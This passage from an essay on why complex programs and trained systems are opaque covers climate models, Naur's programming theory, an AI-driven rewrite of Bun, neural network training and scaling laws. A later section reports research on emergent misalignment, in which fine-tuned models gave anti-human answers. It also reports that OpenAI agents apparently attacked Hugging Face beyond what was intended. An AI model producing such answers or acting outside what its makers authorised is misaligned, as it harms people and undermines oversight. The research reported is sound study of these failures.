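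None of this worked, because Beer never found a useful way to connect the creatures to a factory. Pickering regards this as a practical failure, but the law of requisite variety suggests that it was also one of principle. A pond has plenty of variety, but a controller also needs to give the right response to each disturbance, and nothing about a pond makes its responses right for a steelworks. Connecting the pond to a factory means deciding what the pond will sense, what its movements will change, and which results count as good. Beer had hoped to avoid that work by not designing the brain.

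Beer's examples also give too little support to the claim that some systems are unknowable in principle. Nobody can know everything about a cup of tea, but people can predict quite well when it will be cool enough to drink. The mill's twelve variables were the same kind of partial knowledge, since Beer's staff had to work out which figures mattered. The homeostat is a poor example of an unknowable system, because Ashby could read its settings once it had stopped.

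Beer argued more convincingly that managers can't prepare for every event and need ways to respond to the unexpected. Conant and Ashby describe the drawback of relying only on such responses. A cow has a reflex that generates heat, but only after its blood has cooled. It also has sensors in its skin, and when cold air blows on them, its temperature rises without falling first. Control that responds only to errors can deal with causes nobody has identified, but it can never prevent the error entirely. A rolling mill that buys too much steel one month can correct this by buying less the next, but at Three Mile Island, much of the core had melted before the operators understood what was wrong.

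## Opacity in large programs and simulations

No drawing of the Three Mile Island plant could have shown that its relief valve had stuck open. The makers of a program should be better placed than a reactor's engineers because they can read any instruction in it, but large programs contain far more instructions than anyone reads. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) puts the code of a general circulation model, which simulates the Earth's atmosphere and oceans, at several million lines. Philosophers of science describe such programs as opaque, but they disagree about what the word should mean and how much opacity matters.

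### What opacity is

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines two kinds of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

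The parity checker is opaque in the first sense to a builder who has lost track of its state, until the builder tests it. A climate simulation is opaque in the second, essential sense, because it involves more calculations than any person could examine. Laplace's intelligence could examine them all, so even essential opacity depends partly on who is examining the program.

Humphreys doesn't specify which elements are relevant, since this depends on the process. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If a builder has missed the parity checker's pattern of odd and even numbers, the definition covers this case only if a pattern counts as an element. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition is too narrow, and the parity checker is one reason to agree. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects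 that some opacity doesn't come from people's limitations. Moore's three-state box seems to be an example, since after one press no outside observer, however clever, can always work out its starting state.

### Where it comes from and what it hides

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its program secret, the person looking at it may lack the skill to read code, or the program may work on a scale and by methods that don't suit human reasoning. Designers usually have both the code and the skill, so only the third source is a serious problem for the maker's argument. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets secrecy and lack of skill aside for a similar reason. She focuses on what a skilled person may still not know: the algorithm, its realisation in code, or a particular run of the program.

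The algorithm is the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Two programs can follow the same algorithm with very different code, so a person can know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. Creel's example is a scientist who uses a ready-made Python function for integration. The function may accept data of an unexpected type and return a number without doing the calculation the scientist intended. Reading the scientist's own code won't reveal the error, because the error lies in a wrong assumption about someone else's code.

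To understand a particular run of a program, a person has to understand the hardware and the data as well as the algorithm and the code. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, and a programmer who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would find nothing wrong in either.

Creel argues that having one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't guarantee having another, and she uses this against Humphreys, who suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. People can already read a record of the run afterwards, so speed isn't the main obstacle. Checking every step might take more than a lifetime, and someone who did it might still not understand how the steps together produce the result. A person who follows one input through the program also learns little about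 how it handles others, since the shortest path may only print an error message.

The table matches Burrell's sources (the first three rows) and Creel's targets (the last three) to the four kinds of designer's knowledge.

| What causes or constitutes the opacity | Knowledge mainly missing | How a designer might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Construction | Usually has it already, except for bought-in parts |
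| Lack of skill | Consequences and explanation | Training, or help from an expert |
| Scale and method | Consequences and explanation | Only in part, by experiment and analysis |
| Unknown algorithm | Explanation | Finding a shorter rule for what the program does |
| Unknown realisation in code | Construction | A map of the parts and how they interact |
| Unknown run | Present state and its history | Logs, and checks on hardware and data |

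The match isn't exact. For example, knowing a program's realisation in code, in Creel's sense, includes knowing how the parts bring about the result, so reading the program's text gives a person only part of that knowledge. A person can also have all three of her kinds of knowledge without knowing every consequence of the program, as with Antihydra.

### Tracing an error in a climate model

Climate scientists divide their models into modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. These modules contain parameterisations, small sub-models that stand in for processes too fine or complicated to calculate directly, such as cloud formation. According to Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016), a cloud parameterisation typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most of which have no clear physical meaning. Scientists tune these numbers until the behaviour of the whole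 model fits known observations.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand a climate model analytically, which means identifying how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons before criticising them. The modules affect one another while the model runs, so its behaviour results from their combination. Programmers also add kludges, which are fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, which makes it harder to remove anything.

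Suppose that a cloud module makes the simulated Earth 1 °C too warm and an ice module makes it 1 °C too cold, so the average temperature comes out right. If a team replaces the cloud module with a perfect one, the model becomes 1 °C too cold, and the improvement looks like a mistake. The team might compensate by adding a 1 °C correction to the ocean module. That correction makes sense only while the ice module stays wrong, and a newcomer who looked for the fault in the ocean module would not find it there. Lenhard reports that tuning does make errors compensate for one another. Simon's watchmakers could finish each unit before joining it to the others, but modellers can judge a cloud parameterisation only inside a particular model.

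Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence comes from projects that compare models. In the first large project, begun in 1989, 31 groups ran their atmospheric models with the same sea temperatures and sea ice. The organisers hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components. A decade later they conceded that they could not explain some of the errors the comparison had revealed, and later projects almost dropped this aim.

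O'Loughlin answers that this failure may have had more to do with the comparison than with the models. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of each one mostly stayed with the group that built it. Even if every group had completely understood its own model, explaining why two models disagreed would have been hard. In 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed changing only one thing at a time as a "first law of climate modeling".

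He also describes cases in which scientists did trace errors. When the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave its model new emissions data, the simulated surface became too warm. The scientists ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified cloud production, which depends on particles in the air, as the primary cause. In a study of 15 models, the results of some implied that the ocean carried heat northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the direction was correct. A third group compared only four models and traced one model's unusual ozone results to chemical reactions missing from that model.

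These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever trace an error to a part of a climate model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that doing so is extremely difficult, since tracing one error took almost 300 runs. In *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* (2023), O'Loughlin and his colleagues say only that scientists can "sometimes" attribute a model's failures to specific components, which seems about right.

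Lenhard and Winsberg also want to know how much each part contributes, and that question may have no answer. If the new emissions data and the new cloud module each cause no error when introduced alone, but together make the model 2 °C too warm, there is no fact about how much of that error is due to the cloud module. Bremermann's two switches had the same structure. O'Loughlin objects that the standard is obscure, partly because a critic could use it to reject any diagnosis. A team that can't divide the error among the parts may still know which change would remove it, which is often enough for a repair.

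### Programs that outlive their authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, included a chapter on "incomprehensible programs" in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote about the very large systems that governments, armed forces and companies had begun to rely on. Teams of programmers build such a system over many years, and by the time it comes into use, most of them have left or moved on to other work. After that, no single person or small group understands how it works.

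Weizenbaum thought this opacity had two bad effects. People act on the decisions of programs whose rules nobody can state, and nobody dares to change those rules much because a large change might break the system beyond repair, so the programs can only grow. He believed that what Wiener described as a possibility in 1960 had already happened.

Lenhard saw how such programs come about when he visited a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating a tall steel column in which reactions take place. They had built their program around commercial modules whose code they could not see and which people in the field knew to be bad. So they altered their own code until the simulation ran as expected "in known cases". Someone reading their program ten years later would find alterations with no scientific purpose, but not the faults that explain them, which are in the commercial modules. Lenhard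 writes that simulation models are historical objects in this sense.

Weizenbaum moves rather quickly from the claim that no one person understands a program to the claim that it is incomprehensible. Ten people may each understand a tenth of it and be able to answer almost any question by talking to one another. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur focused on this kind of knowledge in his essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. By "theory" he meant the ability to explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how to fit in a new requirement.

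One of Naur's cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. A second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full text, notes on the design and advice from the original authors. Even so, several of their main proposals made no use of facilities the compiler already had and instead added patches that would have spoilt its structure. The original authors saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had extended the compiler without that advice, the old structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless.

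Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from the documents alone and might do better to discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh.

Naur's evidence is two projects he knew about, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. His claim that revival is strictly impossible is too strong for small programs. People worked out Antihydra's rule about odd and even numbers from its table, with no designer to ask. Naur could reply that Antihydra serves no purpose outside itself, whereas a payroll program contains decisions about tax law and trade unions that its text doesn't explain. He is probably right about such programs, because a new team can read the code and run it to see what it does, but can't recover reasons that nobody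 wrote down.

### Code written by AI

Naur assumed that somebody had the theory to begin with. In 2026 an AI model rewrote most of Bun, a large program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript, in a few days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so he is not a neutral observer.

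The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* describes how Sumner ran four groups of 16 copies of Claude side by side. In about two days they converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, and every change went through two "adversarial" reviews before it entered the new version. None of the new code compiled at that point, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

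The port took 11 days and added more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of that time monitoring the work, reading the output for problems and telling Claude to change the process that had produced them. Reading a million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take over eleven and a half days, longer than the port itself. Sumner relied instead on the reviews and on a set of tests with a million assertions, each checking that the program does one particular thing correctly. The tests didn't depend on the programming language, so they could check both the old program and the new one.

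These tests show a great deal about the code's consequences, but they don't explain the code. The reviews help only as far as the reviewer can see what the writer missed, and a model that reviews its own work may miss the same things again. In a later post, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun seemed to be running on millions of devices. This is good evidence that the new Bun works, but a program can work for millions of users and still be dead in Naur's sense.

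Bun is a fairly mild case, however. Sumner was impressed by how closely the new code matched the old, so people who knew why part of the Zig program was written as it was can probably explain its Rust counterpart too. When an AI model designs a program from scratch, nobody starts with that knowledge. A team could still build a theory of the program by studying it and asking the model questions, although the model's explanations of its choices might be wrong.

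Experiments suggest that this effort matters. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. They averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. They finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who let it write the code, but they chose to work that way and may have been keener to learn. The study tested people just after a short session with unfamiliar material, so it doesn't show what a team would understand after a year of maintaining such code.

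A 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied people who already had the theory. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They spent about 9 per cent of their time on those tasks reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written, and some said it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown may well have gone. More worryingly, the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. People who misjudge their own speed that badly may also misjudge how well they have understood a change they approved.

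Both experiments involved far fewer than a million new lines of code. At a million lines, whether people need to understand the code at all is a bigger open question than how carefully they read it.

### Relying on what nobody can follow

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that people can gain knowledge from a simulation even though some of it stays opaque to them. They call their view computational reliabilism. It adapts process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. The argument runs roughly as follows:

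1. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation.
2. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs most of the time, whether or not the believer can follow the process.
3. People can have good evidence that a simulation is reliable without checking every step.
4. If a simulation is reliable, a person who believes its results because of it is therefore justified, even though it is opaque.

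The second premise fits many ordinary cases. For example, people were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone knew what a retina does. For the third premise, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence: verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with the world; robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result; the record of earlier successes and failures; and expert knowledge.

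Lenhard's work casts some doubt on the first source. Engineers normally check that a program is correct before they ask whether it fits the world. These checks are hard to separate for a cloud parameterisation, because it has no definite content until somebody has tuned its numbers to observations. Its agreement with those observations is therefore weak evidence.

Robustness analysis can be very effective. Creel describes how cosmologists working on a dark energy survey ran the same calculation with two widely used software packages and got different results. The differences led them to coding errors that nobody had noticed, despite the packages' good record. The comparison showed that something was wrong, but people still had to look inside the software to find out what.

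Creel accepts that a record of success is important evidence, but denies that it is enough. A record can leave out failures. At the Large Hadron Collider, software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If it discards a new kind of event, later successes won't reveal the loss unless physicists also keep a random sample of the rejected events.

A program's past success is also weak evidence of how it will behave in new conditions. If a program has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, a statistician can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times, but only if future cases resemble the tests. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed much faster, and a value that depended on that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest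 number the program could store in the 16 bits reserved for it. The guidance unit shut down about 37 seconds after ignition. The backup unit, running the same code, had just failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers of Ariane 4 knew that the value had no protection. They had correctly worked out that it could not get too large on their rocket, but the inquiry found no record of this reasoning in the code itself. The reasoning, which Naur would have called part of the program's theory, was not passed on with the code.

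Durán and Formanek could answer, correctly, that the software was reliable for Ariane 4 and that nobody had validated it for Ariane 5. A simulation of the new flight path would have revealed the fault. But to decide whether a new case is enough like the old ones for the program's record to count, someone has to know what the program's success depends on. Expert knowledge, the fourth source of reliability that Durán and Formanek list, can supply this by making the program a little less opaque to somebody.

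Scientists use climate models to study a world with twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, which nobody has measured with instruments. They have excellent reasons to expect energy to be conserved there, but much weaker reasons to expect that two dozen cloud parameters, tuned to the climate of recent decades, will still have the right values. A team that knows which results depend mainly on energy conservation and which on the cloud parameters can decide how far to trust each result without following every step of a run.

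## Systems that are trained instead of specified

Climate modellers tune a few dozen numbers inside a program whose equations people wrote. In a trained system, an automatic search sets nearly all the detailed workings, and people write only the search and the test that guides it. These systems are the hardest case for step 1 of the maker's argument, that the designer chose, or at least knows, every part and every rule.

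### A circuit that nobody designed

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program to search for an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), had to give a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a chip with 64 by 64 small cells, whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory, so software can rewire it. The program could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, controlled by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million, and many people thought the task was impossible.

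The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the current strings, favouring those with high scores. It sometimes combined two strings to make a new one, and it flipped two or three random bits in each new string.

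At first, the best circuit gave 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson worked on something else while the program ran, and stopped it after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By then it had tested about 250,000 of some 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

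To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit less reliable. Holding one of them constant stopped the circuit from working properly, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

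The circuit worked over the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during the search, but began to make mistakes outside it. When Thompson loaded the same bits into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. He had a full list of the bits, but the list specified only what the chip's manufacturer meant the cells to do, and the circuit relied on properties of the silicon that nobody had written down. If "parts" includes those properties, step 2 of the maker's argument holds, but step 1 is false because nobody knew them all.

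Later analysis explained much of this. The unconnected cells slightly altered critical delays in neighbouring signal paths. Engineers also worked out how most of the circuit turned a brief oscillation into a steady output. But whenever the input went high, the whole circuit seemed to settle within about 20 nanoseconds and then do nothing. When the input went low again, up to half a millisecond later, the circuit gave the right answer within 200 nanoseconds. Something must have kept track of the pulse's length in the meantime, but the engineers could not find it. They monitored power consumption and internal signals, simulated the circuit, and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked. Their best guess was that a small electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere.

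Ashby could read the homeostat's settings off its switches once it had stopped, but the engineers here did not know what physical quantity held the circuit's internal state. They could still conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal use, because each high half-cycle of the input reset its logic.

### How training sets the numbers

A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, people choose the architecture, which is the form of the calculation, and the data. They also choose an objective, a formula that scores how bad an output is. This score is the loss. The weights usually start as random numbers, and the training program then repeats four steps:

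1. Take some examples from the data and calculate the network's outputs.
2. Calculate the loss.
3. Work out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 0.5 and the correct output for an input of 2 is 3, the network outputs 1 and the loss is 4. The loss is then falling at a rate of 8 for each unit added to *w*. If the program moves the weight by 0.05 times that rate, *w* becomes 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. A second step brings *w* to 1.14 and the loss to 0.52, and *w* eventually settles at 1.5. The programmer didn't enter that value, but it is easy to explain because it is 3 divided by 2.

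A language model is a network trained on text, which software first divides into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Reading them at one a second would take about 5,500 years. Nobody could explain one of them the way anyone can explain the 1.5, because its value depended on all the others and on a vast amount of text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may also reward answers that people or other programs rate highly.

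In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers can't say in any detail why a model writing a summary picks one word and not another. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these.

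Amodei also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which goes too far. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and Thompson's circuit is an earlier example from engineering. Amodei was arguing for more research of a kind his company does, but admitting that it can't explain its own product is unlikely to help the company sell it.

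The designers of a trained system wrote its architecture and training program, and can give reasons for what they wrote. They did not choose the weights, which training produced, though they can read or change any of them.

Step 1 can still be read as true of trained systems, because it says "chose, *or at least knows*" and someone with the file knows every weight. But read that way, it gives the argument much less support, because nobody ever had a reason for a particular weight, except that it had helped to lower the loss. Braitenberg could explain his carts because he had put in each wire himself and knew what it was for. Naur's programmers could lose the reasons behind a program when a team broke up, but somebody had once known those reasons.

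The makers of a trained model can record its present state when they run it themselves, and they can find out how it responds to any single input by running it on that input. But they mostly lack an explanation of why it responds as it does.

### Is a language model a non-trivial machine?

When a language model's weights are fixed, the same text always leads to the same probabilities for the next token, at least in exact arithmetic. One pass through the model is therefore a trivial machine in von Foerster's sense, though an enormous one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

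To write a longer answer, the software adds the chosen token to the text and feeds the result back in. The text so far now acts as an internal state, and every output changes it, so the machine is non-trivial. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any language model that works this way, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on how much text it can take in at once, is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. Each state is a possible text. When the text reaches the limit, the oldest token drops out to make room for the new one.

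Zekri and colleagues also trained a tiny model whose whole table they could write down. It read at most three tokens at a time, each either 0 or 1, so it had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, and 14 prompts were enough to show everything it could do. Its training data was a series in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was odd or even. They estimated that GPT-3's table has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, while its training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Almost every row of that table is therefore for a text that nobody has written or tested.

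This internal state is unusually easy to inspect because it consists of text. The company may hide some of that text from users, such as the standing instructions, but its engineers can read that part too. Starting a new conversation returns the machine to its starting state, like the reset button on the parity checker. The machine even becomes trivial again if a whole answer counts as one output. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as a fixed mapping from prompts to answers, and controls the random choices so that the mapping stays fixed.

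A reset doesn't clear everything if the model is part of an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps and may store notes between tasks. Suppose that in March an agent saves a note that a certain software test always fails and can be ignored. In June a different user asks it to check a program, and it reads the note and overlooks a real fault. The June request doesn't explain the mistake, so an engineer who can't see the note will have to go back to what happened in March, as with Ashby's magnetic tape.

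Answers also vary because the software usually picks the next token at random, according to the probabilities. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Engineers can remove this random choice by always taking the most likely token, but answers from commercial services still vary even then.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, traces most of this remaining variation to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely,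 a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, which changes the rest of the answer.

A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that in the lab's test the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, but only one after the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts the diagnosis and describes building the remedy into SGLang, another program for running models. The number of other people using the server affected the answer, so the variation wasn't really random. The users' description left out that number, just as a description of Ashby's pendulum might leave out its velocity.

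Suppose engineers freeze the weights, always take the most likely token, apply the lab's remedy, erase any stored notes and look at a single pass. These steps remove the changing state and the chance variation, and the engineers can read every number in the model. In most cases, they still can't explain why it gives one token a higher probability than another. The huge number of possible inputs isn't the reason either, because a program that counts the tokens in a prompt has just as many, and one sentence explains what it does with all of them.

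Von Foerster distinguished trivial machines from nontrivial ones, which have an internal state that changes. This distinction does not explain the main reason language models are hard to understand. A striking clock has a changing internal state and is easy to understand. A language model with frozen weights is a trivial machine, but nobody has a short and accurate description of it.

### Emergent misalignment

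Missing explanations matter more because makers cannot reliably predict what training will produce. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result they had found by accident, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw, without warning. They then asked the model about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

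On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful or anti-human views or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reported a rate of around 50 per cent for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had this effect. The teaching examples are the more informative control because they contained flawed code too, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. The effect was also pronounced in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and although anyone can download that model's weights, having them did not help anyone predict the effect.

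After a surprising result, people often feel that they would have expected it. Before publication, Betley's team therefore asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Those surveyed hadn't trained the models, but a company that wanted a forecast would have asked people much like them.

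Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. On 168 questions outside those subjects, their rates of misaligned answers were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent.

Much lower rates need more caution. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that training on harmless but unusual preferences also produced misaligned answers. These made up 5.9 per cent of coherent answers after training on one set of aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on a set of scatological ones. Another group had found a similar rate, 4 per cent, after training on misaligned code. Almost any unusual fine-tuning may therefore produce a rate of a few per cent. This doesn't explain the much higher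 rates, but it is another effect that developers probably would not have predicted from reading the data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that people could have predicted more than they did. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity on 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. They then measured how far each question's activity was from the average for those prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. For the models before fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07.

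The strong correlation probably overstates how well the method predicts an answer to a single question. Li and colleagues sorted the questions into groups of up to 20 and compared group averages, which smooths out much of the variation. They also report the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. Distance was also a poor predictor when they reworded a question or added random tokens to it, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A second method did better on these changes, but it used scores from models that had already gone through the fine-tuning.

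The format of the data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. A developer who checked only the content of the examples would have missed this effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some support to the claim about prediction. They were able to predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from activity recorded beforehand. They then varied the learning schedule, hoping for a model that learnt the narrow task just as well without becoming so misaligned elsewhere, but found no strong example. Researchers can now partly forecast which questions will bring out the problem, but the reason why narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested", according to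 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026).

Makers can also be slow to discover what a finished system has done. In July 2026, OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An expert told Scientific American that the agents' behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended.

### What makers can predict from scale

Makers can predict the training loss much better than the behaviour. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

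*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became, since nobody can predict every next word. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling both *N* and *D* reduces it to about 1.89, so the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 14.4 to 15.1 per cent. Other researchers later found mistakes in the fitted numbers, but the general form of the formula remained valid.

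Such forecasts work for real products. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using runs somewhat larger than those. A company planning a very expensive training run needs such forecasts and can make them without being able to explain any of the model's weights.

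The loss is predictable for much the same reason as the share of reds on Ashby's roulette wheel. Both are averages over an enormous number of cases, so they reveal little about any one of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives to the correct answer rises from 10 to 99 per cent. The model has gone from useless at arithmetic to rather good at it, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00002, which is too little to notice on a graph.

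OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet had been wise, even though they were also told how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

Some changes look sudden only because of how people measure them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear abruptly because researchers give credit only for completely correct answers. If an answer needs ten correct steps and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer jumps from about 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted the jump, but only if they knew which ability to measure. Before 2025, few people would have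 thought to check whether training a model on insecure code changed its answers about the future of humanity.

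## What makers learn by examining trained networks

A company that has trained a language model can read any of its weights, record all its internal activity, change any number and run the model again. Access and patience are not enough to understand the model, contrary to step 4 of the maker's argument, which equates knowing what a system does with understanding it. The company also needs a method for turning the numbers into an explanation, and it is hard to tell whether a method works when nobody knows the right answer. One way to check is to try the method on a machine people already understand.

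### Brain research on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Another team had removed a chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

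Electrical engineering students learn that a microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone to this description.

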